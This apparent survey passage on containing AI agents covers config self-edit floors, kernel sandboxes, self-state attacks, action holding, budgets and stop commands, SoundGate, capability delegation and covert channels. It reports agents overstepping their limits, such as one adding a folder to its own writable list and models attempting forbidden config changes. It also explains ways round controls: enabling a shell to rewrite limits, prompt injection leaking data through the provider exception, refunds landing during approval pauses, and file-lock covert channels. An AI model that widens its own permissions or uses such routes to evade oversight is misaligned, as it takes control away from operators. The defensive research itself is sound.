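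An environment variable selects the mode when the program starts. Strict mode rejects unsigned modules, while permissive mode, the default, loads them with a warning. Nobody can switch modes while the program is running, but anyone who controls how it starts can change the variable and restart it. The program therefore fails Metere's own test. A separate build that never reads the variable would pass the test. Metere mentions a commercial edition built on the open one but does not describe its design.

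### Refusing the agent's edits to its own limits

Making every setting unchangeable would also remove a useful feature. Many agents can edit their own configuration, so a user can ask the agent to turn on web search instead of finding the right line in a file. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied the risks of this feature in their own agent system, Dispach. In the incident that prompted the study, a user asked the agent to create a file in the user's home folder, where it did not have permission to write. The agent added the folder to its own list of writable locations and then wrote the file.

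Hossain and Mahmud let the agent change its capabilities, such as which tools are enabled, but not its limits. The limits include where it may write, who may send it messages, and the settings of the checks themselves. They built this rule, which they call a containment floor, into the tool that saves configuration changes. The tool refuses changes to six protected fields even when the owner asks for them in the conversation, because it can't tell the owner from a stranger whose message the agent is reading. The owner can still edit the configuration file by hand.

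They tested the floor against instructions in the prompt. Six requests asked directly for a forbidden change. Another six described a goal, such as using the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected field. Six more asked for permitted changes, to check that the protection did not block them. The table shows how often a forbidden change reached the file with gpt-5.6-luna, the stronger of the two main models.

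| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the forbidden fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts together | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Containment floor | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt stopped the requests whose wording resembled its own and made no clear difference to the others. An operator who tests a prompt only with such requests would therefore conclude that it works.

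Hossain and Mahmud also counted attempts, because a model that never tries to make a forbidden change will save none. Across both main models and two versions of the floor, the models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. Permitted changes went through about as often as they did without protection. The zero is unsurprising, since the code refuses forbidden writes every time, but the attempts show that the models did test the floor.

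The differences between prompts are based on only six wordings of each type, repeated several times. The researchers also found a bug in their software that put messages to the model in the wrong order after its first call in each turn, and all of these results are from before the fix.

The floor protects only one tool, so an agent with a shell can rewrite the configuration file directly. Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge this large gap and advise anyone who relies on the floor not to give the agent a shell. But enabling the shell counts as a permitted capability change, so the agent can give itself one. In the public release, a newly enabled tool works without a restart, so the agent can enable the shell and rewrite the file in a single session.

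The distinction between capabilities and limits fails here because a shell lets the agent change any limit stored in a file it can write to. Adding the shell to the protected fields would stop the agent from enabling it through the configuration tool. But an operator who wants the agent to have a shell still needs a barrier that the agent cannot use the shell to bypass.

### Rules that a running program cannot lift

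enclawed has a similar gap. Its network check runs inside the assistant's own program, and Metere notes that the check does not cover a separate program, such as `curl`, that the assistant starts. A kernel rule covers both.

On Linux, seccomp filters and Landlock's restrictions on files and network ports stay on a process until it ends, and they also apply to every process it starts. A process can apply them to itself without administrator rights, but it must first set a permanent flag that stops it from gaining extra rights by launching a more privileged program. It can add more restrictions later, but a request must then satisfy all of them, so each addition can only reduce what the process may do.

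Some rules are too complicated to express in this way. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that splits rules between the kernel and a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules whose outcome is known in advance, such as which folders a program may write to. The supervisor handles rules that depend on what the program does, such as which host it wants to contact, and the kernel pauses each of these requests until the supervisor answers. Sandlock sets up the restrictions and the supervisor before any untrusted code runs, which avoids the start-up problem that affected Claude Code.

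If the supervisor checked a network address and then told the kernel to proceed, another part of the untrusted program could replace the address between the two steps. To prevent this race, Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself. If it cannot decide safely, it refuses the request. It also refuses to start on Linux versions older than 6.12, because they lack some of the protections it needs, whereas OpenParallax starts anyway and records the problem.

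The program that uses Sandlock can also tighten restrictions during a task. Installing software requires network access, but running the tests afterwards often does not, so the program can withdraw access between the two steps. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names to enforce restrictions, because hostile code can rename `curl` or reproduce what it does.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up time, and all ten of the researchers' basic checks gave the expected result. These checks show that the mechanism works, but they are little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The supervisor and the Linux kernel are both part of the trusted computing base. A team could review Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines of code, but the kernel has tens of millions.

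### Barriers that also block approved changes

A kernel barrier can stop a shell from rewriting the agent's settings, but it creates a problem for files the agent is supposed to update. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) examined an agent's stored memory, instructions and configuration, which they call its self-state. In one experiment, they protected a memory file in five ways and tried six ways to change it using the agent's own rights.

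| Protection | Methods that still worked |
|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | Replacing the file, deleting it, restoring write permission |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Replacing the file, deleting it |
| Immutable flag on the file | None |
| AppArmor, a system of kernel access rules | None |
| Landlock | None |

Marking a file read-only is weak protection because, on Linux, whether a user can delete or replace a file normally depends on the folder's permissions. Testing only whether the file could be overwritten would not have revealed this weakness, since all five protections blocked overwriting.

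The three complete barriers also rejected an approved update from the same account. Chen and colleagues explain why in general terms. Let *v(x)* be everything that a rule can observe about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file and the type of change. If a harmful write *a* and a legitimate write *b* look the same, so that *v(a) = v(b)*, any rule based only on *v*, however strict, must either block both or allow both, so telling them apart requires more information.

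Monitoring did not solve the problem either. One detector flagged all 55 attacks, but it also flagged 58 of 60 harmless sessions. The most selective methods flagged only 3 of the 60, but they could assess fewer than half of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues suggest making each update a separate security decision. A trusted program could apply changes on the agent's behalf, or the system could accept them only during a specific phase. Different parts of the self-state could require different rights. OpenParallax already does something similar, since its engine can accept changes to memory after a check but never accepts the agent's changes to the configuration file. Chen and colleagues did not build or test any of their proposals, and their prevention experiments covered only one file on Linux.

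### Holding an action until more is known

Sometimes the information a monitor needs appears only after the action. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project, and one step in an online guide is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include this step, but an attacker could use it to plant a harmful script. A monitor that has to decide immediately must either block ordinary work or accept the risk.

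*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, holding the action while the agent continues. The agent runs unmodified in a virtual machine, and its access to the project folder, the network and the user passes through a monitor outside the machine. Scripts the agent writes produce the same file operations and network requests as direct tool calls, so the monitor covers scripts too, which Fokou acknowledges is a gap in Parallax.

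A held file change goes into a temporary layer that only the agent can see. If a network request would change something elsewhere, the monitor can hold it and give the agent a substitute reply. The monitor has to decide whether to allow a request to read a page before sending it, because the agent needs the real answer. In the example, the agent continues with the hook in the temporary layer and saves its code. The hook then runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks the transfer, and a reviewer (a language model or a person) discards the hook based on this evidence.

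The design guarantees that every outside effect passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, as long as the virtual machine has no other exits and the monitor and host work correctly. They don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects, which depends on the operator's policy and the reviewer. The reviewer can never reverse a refusal by the policy, but the operator could weaken the protection considerably by declaring too many sources trusted.

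Kairos makes an exception for traffic to the company that provides the model. The monitor logs this traffic but always releases it, because the design assumes that the provider is not working with the attacker. However, an attacker may not need the provider's help. In a case that Anthropic describes, hidden instructions supplied the key to the attacker's account, which let files leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service. A similar attack could apparently use the exception in Kairos.

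On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos, compared with 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused every action the policy could not approve, instead of holding it for review, was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of tasks. When an attacker adapted its instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos.

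These results cover the decisions but not the barrier. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected them to Kairos through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. The researchers ran each configuration only once. Holding an action back also caused problems when later steps depended on it. When attacked during a set of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without any defence.

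### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

The first design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, had no way to grant exceptions to its limits. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, so injected text or a careless click can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox. Many Cowork users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval.

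The first version ran the whole agent, including the harness, inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. The machine could access the folder the user chose and a folder of Claude settings, but nothing else on the computer. The user's stored passwords stayed outside. No component had the authority to let a command run outside the machine, so persuading the agent or tiring the user could not make that happen. The user still chose which folders to share, and could make them read-only or allow changes but not deletions.

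Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine because the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. A harness outside the machine can still reply and help the user fix the problem. The code that the agent runs stays inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts that code's access to files and the network.

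Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit and could break when the virtual machine updated. Some could not run there because they needed to work with other programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which ones to enable.

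Anthropic's assessment is plausible for code that runs inside the virtual machine. But the first design had no exceptions because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. In the revised design, whether there are exceptions depends on what the harness can do on the user's computer, so the harness is again part of the trusted computing base. The local servers weaken the limit more clearly. If an administrator enables a server that can delete records from a database, the agent can use it to do so, and the virtual machine doesn't prevent this.

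## How can budgets, deadlines and stop commands be made to hold?

A virtual machine restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, but not how often the agent acts or for how long. An agent can take only permitted actions and still retry a failing step all weekend, or keep working after someone has told it to stop.

An operator can budget at least five things: tokens, money, time, actions and the number of agents. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. A money budget covers these charges and the cost of any paid tools. A time budget, or deadline, also limits an agent that is only waiting. A cap on actions limits the number of tool calls. A cap on agents matters because an agent that can start others can multiply the use of everything else.

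*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents running over budget from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days with Claude Code. Khan searched for such failures and chose projects partly because they had them, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. Khan gave three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) a limit on steps or turns and compared their spending with a cap of two cents. All three overspent in all 30 runs, because a step limit counts a long, expensive model call the same as a short one. Two tools that tracked money also overspent every time, because they checked the total only after each call returned. The runs were nearly identical repeats, so 30 out of 30 is not much stronger evidence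 than a single run.

Many budgets are also just settings. Bernstein is a program that coordinates several coding agents. Its *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes a spending guard that warns the operator at 80% of the cap and winds down the agents at 100%. The guard is always present, but its cap is unlimited by default. Zero or a negative number also means unlimited, so an operator who enters 0 to forbid spending removes the limit instead. Bernstein does have one fixed limit, on retries. If a coding agent reports success without saving any work, Bernstein retries once, and no setting raises that number.

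### Ten agents and one balance

Suppose a company caps spending at $100 and its agents have already spent $90. Ten agents working in parallel are each about to make a call that costs $8. Each checks the balance, finds $10 left and goes ahead. The ten calls cost $80, bringing the total to $170. Every check gave the correct balance when it ran, but none accounted for the other nine calls.

To prevent this, the program that keeps the balance must check it and reserve the money in one indivisible step, before the agent spends anything. The first request raises the committed total from $90 to $98. That leaves only $2, so the program refuses the other nine requests.

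The step is indivisible only if the program handles requests one at a time, usually with a lock that makes each request wait for the one before it. The program needs the lock only while it updates the balance, so agents can still make their approved calls in parallel.

Khan reproduced the problem with three agents that shared a small budget, measured in thousandths of a cent. Each call actually cost 23 units, but the safe methods reserved 31 for it.

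| Method | Cap | Agents that made their call | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve the money under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split the cap equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the cap equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first method broke the cap in all 30 trials, and the others never did. But the safe methods also blocked work that would have fit within the cap. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but their reservations totaled 62. Splitting the 60 units equally gave each agent 20, less than a single reservation, so none could start.

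### When a call fails or costs more than expected

If a call costs less than its reservation, the program returns the difference to the budget. If it costs more, spending can exceed the cap even though the reservation step worked. In the example, a call that reserved $8 but cost $13 brings the total to $103. The reservation therefore has to cover the most the call could cost, rather than a typical amount.

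The program can usually calculate this maximum for a model call from the length of the input and the limit it sets on output tokens. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of calls. Counting the tokens with the provider's tool brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

The method doesn't cover reasoning models, which generate hidden text before they answer. Khan writes that providers bill for this text but that the cap on output tokens doesn't limit it. This is a large exception, since many leading models now work this way. For them, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

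Failed calls are harder to account for. If the connection drops, the provider may never have received the request, or it may have produced the answer and charged for it. Returning the reserved money to the budget at once is safe only if the request never arrived. Khan's program counts the whole reservation as spent whenever a call fails. An agent with a bad connection could therefore use up its budget on calls the provider never billed, but it could not exceed the cap.

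*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more precise approach. The system that runs the agents records each operation and makes any necessary reservation before sending it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the system marks the operation as unknown. It can ask the provider for a receipt if one is available, but it does not blindly resend the request. This matters even more for payments than for model calls, because a retry could pay the same invoice twice.

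### Gas, a budget that is part of execution

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, and it also runs programs. No method can tell for every program whether it will finish, so an endless loop could occupy all of these computers. Ethereum prevents this by charging for every operation in a unit called gas.

The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and must be able to pay for all of it in advance. Each operation has a price in gas, which the machine deducts as it carries out the operation. Adding two numbers costs a few units, while storing a new value permanently costs thousands of times as much. If too little gas remains for the next operation, execution stops and the machine undoes the transaction's changes, but the sender still pays for the gas used. If the program finishes early, the sender gets the unused gas back. A program that calls another can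 pass on only gas that it has.

Each operation's definition includes the deduction, so there is no separate budget check to switch off. The computers in the network also check each other's results. If one skipped the deduction, its result would differ and the others would reject it.

For an agent, the equivalent would be a system that cannot make a model or tool call without deducting it from the budget. Khan built something like this in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a value is used only once. Each deduction uses up the old budget and returns a new, smaller one. If a programmer tries to give the same budget to two agents, the program does not compile. A correctly locked counter enforces the cap just as well, but the programmer has to remember the lock, whereas the compiler checks Khan's version automatically.

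Even so, any code that holds the provider's access key can call the model without the call counting against the budget. A stronger version would keep the key in a separate gateway that reserves each call's maximum cost from the budget before forwarding it. The agent would then have no other way to pay for a model. The gateway's operator could still change the cap, because there would be no network of other computers to reject the change.

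If a transaction runs out of budget partway through, Ethereum can undo it because all of the transaction's effects are inside the shared record. But an agent that runs out of money after cancelling a customer's old contract and before setting up the new one leaves the customer with neither. Operators may therefore need to reserve enough money for a whole group of actions before the first one begins.

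### What happens after someone says stop

Deadlines and stop commands have to interrupt work already under way. Bernstein checks its deadlines once per cycle of its main loop, so a task that blocks the loop also blocks the check. A supervisor in a separate process avoids that problem, but ending a program does not undo what it has already done, such as sending an email.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts actually prevent side effects in six agent frameworks. The paper sets out what an operator would expect in four clauses, which together form a "barrier contract":

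- **Approval:** while a run waits for a person's decision, none of its actions that are subject to approval takes place.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes place.
- **Resuming:** each action takes place at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the features, their documentation and common advice to developers. The tests were small programs without a language model, so the results did not depend on a model's behavior. Each program wrote to a log at the point where a real action would have become irreversible. The table shows which failures occurred.

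| Framework | Parallel branch acts during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Lands before the timeout is reported |
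| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests cover versions from mid-2026, and later releases may behave differently.

The first failure happens because frameworks often run several branches of a task at once. Suppose one branch of a refund task requests a manager's approval while another emails the customer that the money is on its way. The framework pauses only the first branch, so the email still goes out, and the manager's rejection cannot recall it. A faster answer would not help, because the email is sent before the framework returns control to anyone who could deliver a decision.

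Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 parallel actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause. The 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps waited, as did the 363 actions that followed the approval request on its own branch.

An action placed directly behind its own approval request is therefore safe from this leak, at least in LangGraph. The leak affects only operators who expect one request to pause the whole run. That expectation is reasonable, because LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the execution of the graph, where "graph" means the whole workflow.

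Actions repeat because both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from the beginning. If the step charged a credit card before it asked for approval, it charges the card again when it restarts. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

In the Python frameworks, cancellation failed when a tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The framework reported the run as cancelled, but the thread completed the action anyway. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even without a separate thread, because JavaScript gives the framework no way to interrupt this kind of work.

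The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and actions still took effect after it expired. OpenAI's kit does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt, which at least avoids implying a limit it cannot enforce. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the late action had finished.

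### The 215 leaking runs

Khan tested whether real models trigger the leak between branches by connecting four models to LangGraph and running each one 100 times on each of three tasks. The action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

The leak occurred every time a model requested the consequential action and a harmless one in the same turn. This is unsurprising, because the test workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models make both requests together on three tasks selected because they encourage it. They do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

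Other tests suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task. Two models tested on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from other researchers, produced 71 batches of tool calls that included a consequential action, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs.

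An attacker can also encourage this pattern. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, models bundled the refund with harmless lookups in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went through during the pause. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action from a parallel branch taking effect while someone was deciding.

### SoundGate

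Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve each side effect before it happens. A short wrapper around each tool sends a request to the gate, and the tool acts only if the gate releases it. The request identifies the run, gives the action a key and states whether the action needs a person's approval. The gate then goes through the following checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action. A tool on a leftover thread may continue its calculations, but its email is not sent.
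2. If the gate has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, the gate refuses it, however often the agent resubmits it.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, the gate releases the action.

The first four checks give SoundGate the four properties Khan calls fence-on-cancel, dedup-on-replay, reject-cancels and hold-until-decided. When Khan repeated the 1,200 model runs with the gate in place, no action leaked. In all six frameworks, the gate also blocked the failures it was designed to address.

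SoundGate holds individual actions rather than pausing a whole run. In the refund example, it holds the customer's email only if the wrapper marks the email as needing approval. Much of the repair therefore consists of marking every consequential action, and a developer who forgets one leaves the same gap as before.

A key such as "refund for order 1234" stays the same when the framework repeats a step, so the gate can detect the repeat. If the wrapper created a new key for each attempt, the gate would release the refund twice. If two different refunds shared a key, the gate would block the second, which is inconvenient but safer than paying the same refund twice.

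The agent must not be able to approve its own actions either. Each decision carries a code computed with a secret, and the gate ignores decisions without a valid code. This works only if the agent cannot read the secret.

#### What the verification covers

Khan first wrote a simplified model of the gate's logic. Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, confirmed the four properties for a version of the model that handles one request at a time. A second tool, TLC, checked every possible order of requests for small numbers of runs and actions and found no violation in about 75 million distinct states. A further proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

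These results apply to the model, so Khan also compared it with the actual program. The two gave the same answers on all 12 million random operations. In three small test cases, another tool, Loom, tried every order in which two threads could interact with the real gate. Khan treats this as evidence from testing, not as proof that the program matches the model.

The work also uncovered two bugs, both since fixed. Random testing found that the gate could release the same action twice, and TLC found that it could record a released action as rejected. Finding these bugs is a good sign for the method, since the gate is small and its author was looking for exactly these errors.

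#### What the gate costs

In 20 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes data), while the conversations took more than half a minute. It blocked none of the 20 legitimate writes. To preserve its decisions through a crash, the gate has to save them to disk before it responds, which typically takes 7 to 11 milliseconds.

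These figures exclude the time a person needs to decide, because the test approved every write automatically. In real use, a held action waits until someone responds. Khan also tested a timer that rejects the action after a set period. If the gate fails, the wrappers block every action, so an outage halts all work that depends on the gate.

#### The paths around it

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning every tool call must pass through SoundGate. One unwrapped tool or an unrestricted shell lets an agent bypass it. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that needs it.

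Khan therefore tested a stricter arrangement in which the kernel lets the tools connect only to the gate. If someone forgets to wrap a tool, the result is then an error instead of an unapproved action. Other kernel rules can block routes through shared files or other programs on the same machine. In a real deployment, a program outside the confinement would have to send each released email, because the tool could no longer reach a mail server. This resembles Fokou's design, in which the process that runs the model has no tools of its own.

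A cancelled run can also keep spending money. SoundGate controls side effects, but a leftover thread can keep making model calls if it can still reach the provider. A complete stop command would also make the budget gateway refuse further calls from that run. These controls don't bind the operator, who can restart the agent without the gate.

### What a budget cannot limit

Deleting a customer database can take one tool call, a few hundred tokens and less than a second. A budget tight enough to prevent that would also prevent the agent from doing anything useful. Zhang therefore treats remaining budget as necessary but not sufficient for an action. The action must also be covered by a permission, fall within the current task, and either satisfy the policy or get a person's approval.

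Budgets work better against harms that build up through repetition, such as spam, password guessing or a growing bill, than against harms that take only one action. A cap of 20 emails an hour limits a spam campaign, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking a salary list in a single email.

An operator could adapt the idea of gas by deducting more points from an agent's budget for more dangerous actions. Reading a file might use 1 point, sending an email 50 and deleting a record 10,000. This could work when each tool does one well-defined thing. But a shell can list a folder or erase it, so the number of points would have to depend on the command. Something would then have to judge how dangerous each command is, and the budget would be only as reliable as that judgement.

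Stop commands have a similar weakness, because they can prevent only actions the agent has not yet taken. Someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, and the June alert at OpenAI shows that noticing it is not enough.

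## How can communication and delegation between agents be limited?

When one agent can create others and hand them parts of a task, three things can go wrong, and each needs its own limit. Agents may exchange messages that nobody intended, as they did on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A sub-agent may gain rights that its parent never had. Agents may also combine steps that the rules allow separately into something the rules forbid. For example, if one agent may read customer records and another may send email, a single message between them is enough to leak the records without either exceeding its rights.

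### Who can reach whom

A capability, in the security sense, is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use one resource. In an object-capability system, agents and tools can interact only by sending messages along references they hold, and there are four ways to obtain a reference:

- **Initial conditions:** the agent holds the reference when the system starts.
- **Creation:** an agent that creates another receives the only reference to it.
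- **Endowment:** the creator gives the new agent some of the references it holds itself.
- **Introduction:** an agent that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other.

Suppose a planner starts with a reference to a notes folder, a tool that stores only text. The planner creates a researcher and a writer and gives each a reference to the folder. Each arrow below is a reference.

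```
             Planner
            /   |   \
           v    |    v
  Researcher    |    Writer
           \    |    /
            v   v   v
           Notes folder
```

The four rules determine which other links can ever arise.

| New link | Can it arise? |
|---|---|
| Between researcher and writer, in either direction | Only if the planner introduces them |
| From researcher or writer to planner | Only if the planner hands out a reference to itself |
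| From the folder to an agent | No, because the folder accepts only text |
| From any of them to a payment tool | No, unless someone outside the graph supplies a reference |

A reviewer can work this out without knowing how the models behave. If the planner might be hostile, the reviewer treats the links that depend on it as possible, but the payment tool is still out of reach.

The researcher and the writer can already communicate, though, because one can leave a note in the folder for the other to read. Any two agents that can write to and read from the same tool have a channel. The planner could make this channel one-way by giving the researcher a write-only reference to the folder and the writer a read-only one. It could also give them references to a go-between that forwards their requests, and later switch the go-between off to withdraw access.

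*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) argues that an access control system should distribute the rights needed for cooperation while limiting the spread of dangerous ones. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the conclusions of earlier analyses that capability systems could not confine a program or withdraw its rights.

A model produces only text, so the harness has to keep the references in a separate list for each agent. If the researcher asks to message the writer, the harness refuses because the writer isn't on the researcher's list. Access keys and secret links don't provide this protection because they are text. An agent that knows a key can leave it in the notes folder, and whoever reads the note gains the access it grants.

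### Sub-agents that cannot contact each other

In OpenParallax, as Fokou describes it, a main agent can create sub-agents, but these cannot create further agents or contact each other. The engine relays all communication between agents. A sub-agent receives a task description and returns a result, without access to the main agent's conversation or memory. Unlike the main agent, it cannot load more tools after it is created.

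Requiring agents to communicate only through the engine reduces the number of paths to monitor. For 1,200 agents, it replaces 719,400 possible direct connections (1,200 × 1,199 / 2) with 1,200 links to the engine, and one program can record all the traffic.

A compromised agent could still spread the compromise to others, although Fokou concludes that it cannot. The engine checks tool calls, but a hijacked sub-agent can put malicious instructions in its result, and the main agent may copy them into the next sub-agent's task. Two sub-agents with file tools for the same folder could also leave each other notes.

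### Rights common to the whole chain

If a sub-agent inherits its parent's rights, it gets far more access than a small subtask needs. If it uses its own rights, the parent can use it to do things the parent has no right to do. Delegation by intersection avoids the second problem by limiting each agent to those of its rights that everyone above it in the chain also holds. It also reduces the first problem, provided each agent starts with a narrow set of rights.

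Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to prepare for a meeting with a supplier. The planning agent passes part of the work to an invoice agent, which asks a summary agent for help.

| Link in the chain | Its own rights | Rights common to the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read contracts, read invoices, send email, pay invoices | All four |
| Planning agent | Read contracts, read invoices, send email | Read contracts, read invoices, send email |
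| Invoice agent | Read invoices, pay invoices | Read invoices |
| Summary agent | Read invoices, send email | Read invoices |

The invoice agent can pay invoices for the finance department, but not for this planning agent, which lacks that right. Without the rule, the planning agent could get an invoice paid by asking the invoice agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its rights on behalf of a caller that has fewer. The summary agent cannot send email in this chain, because the invoice agent lacks that right and no later agent can restore it.

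*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) bases its design for company agents on this rule. One part of the system, the reasoning plane, decides on each action, and four others carry out the decision in the network, identity systems, devices and data stores. An agent's effective rights are *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ, where *K*₀ is the set of rights held by the person who starts the chain and *K*ₙ is the set held by the agent about to act. Adding a link to the chain can therefore reduce the agent's effective rights but never expand them.

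The design also checks each delegation when it happens. The system rejects as malformed any policy that grants a sub-agent a right its parent lacks, without weighing that policy against other rules. In the example, the invoice agent would enter the chain with only the right to read invoices. If this check always works, the intersection removes no further rights and is only a second safeguard. Every right has an expiry time, which a sub-agent can make earlier but not later. Each delegator signs its step so that others can detect changes.

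The rule is built in to the extent that no policy can express an exception to it. But the operator chooses the rights at the top of the chain, and a manager who starts with access to everything can pass all of it down. Tallam's design also records each delegator's rights at the moment of delegation. If the manager loses access to invoices an hour later, the chain keeps that right until it expires, so expiry times should be short.

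Tallam tested the rule on 5,000 random chains up to six levels deep. The program computed the correct intersection every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a right that the parent did not hold. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so checking the rule adds little delay.

Tallam calls this property-based testing and does not claim that it proves the program correct. The test is modest evidence, because computing an intersection is easy and the agents and enforcement systems were simulated. It did not cover complete mediation of real tools, which is the hard part.

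### Permitted steps that add up

Intersection limits an agent's rights but not its influence on other agents. The summary agent cannot send email, but the planning agent can. After reading a malicious invoice, the summary agent could write in its summary that someone should email the supplier's contract to an outside address.

A single agent can also cause harm by combining permitted steps. A coding agent may need permission to read passwords, so that it can configure a program, and permission to publish code changes outside the company. A check that considers each action separately allows both, so the agent can publish the passwords. Tallam therefore lets earlier actions in a session restrict later ones. When the test program was given a read of confidential data followed by an attempt to send something outside, it withdrew the right to send.

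An agent can also avoid an approval requirement by splitting an action into smaller ones. If large refunds require approval, a support agent could issue several small credits instead. Tallam ties the approval to the right to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses, so the small credits need approval too.

Someone has to identify the dangerous combinations of actions in advance, and the record of earlier actions has to cover every agent involved. If one agent reads the passwords, another publishes the code, and the system keeps a separate record for each agent, neither record shows a violation. Ideally, the system would check the whole plan before the first step, but Tallam notes that few agent products expose the plan to outside checks. Most implementations could therefore act only when an agent makes a tool call.

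*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) addresses secret coordination between agents by separating their roles. Each operation has a contract that specifies its inputs, conditions and results. One agent carries out the operation, and a separate verifier checks it against the contract. Checks on structure, such as whether an output has the right format, must use deterministic code without a language model. Changing a contract requires rebuilding and redeploying its verifier, so an operator cannot loosen the contract by changing a setting.

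The design also gives every run an identifier and erases the agents' working memory after the run. In ElBendary's example of screening job applications, this stops instructions hidden in one applicant's résumé from staying in memory and affecting the next applicant.

The argument that the design exposes collusion is weaker. Every permitted interaction appears in a log, and after a run the verifier compares the log with the agent's own account. ElBendary argues that a secret interaction would cause a mismatch, but the log and the account would still match if the interaction were missing from both. The comparison therefore catches only agents that report their own collusion. It also assumes that no agent can alter the log, which ElBendary acknowledges. The paper reports no prototype or tests.

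### The confinement problem

A log cannot record messages sent through a channel that its designer never noticed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode information in the customer's bill, and the owner receives a copy. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

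Programs can also communicate through file locks. Suppose the system never lets one program read a file while another writes to it. The confined program can only read the file, but it can send a 1 by opening it and a 0 by leaving it closed. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files tell each side when the other is ready for the next bit.

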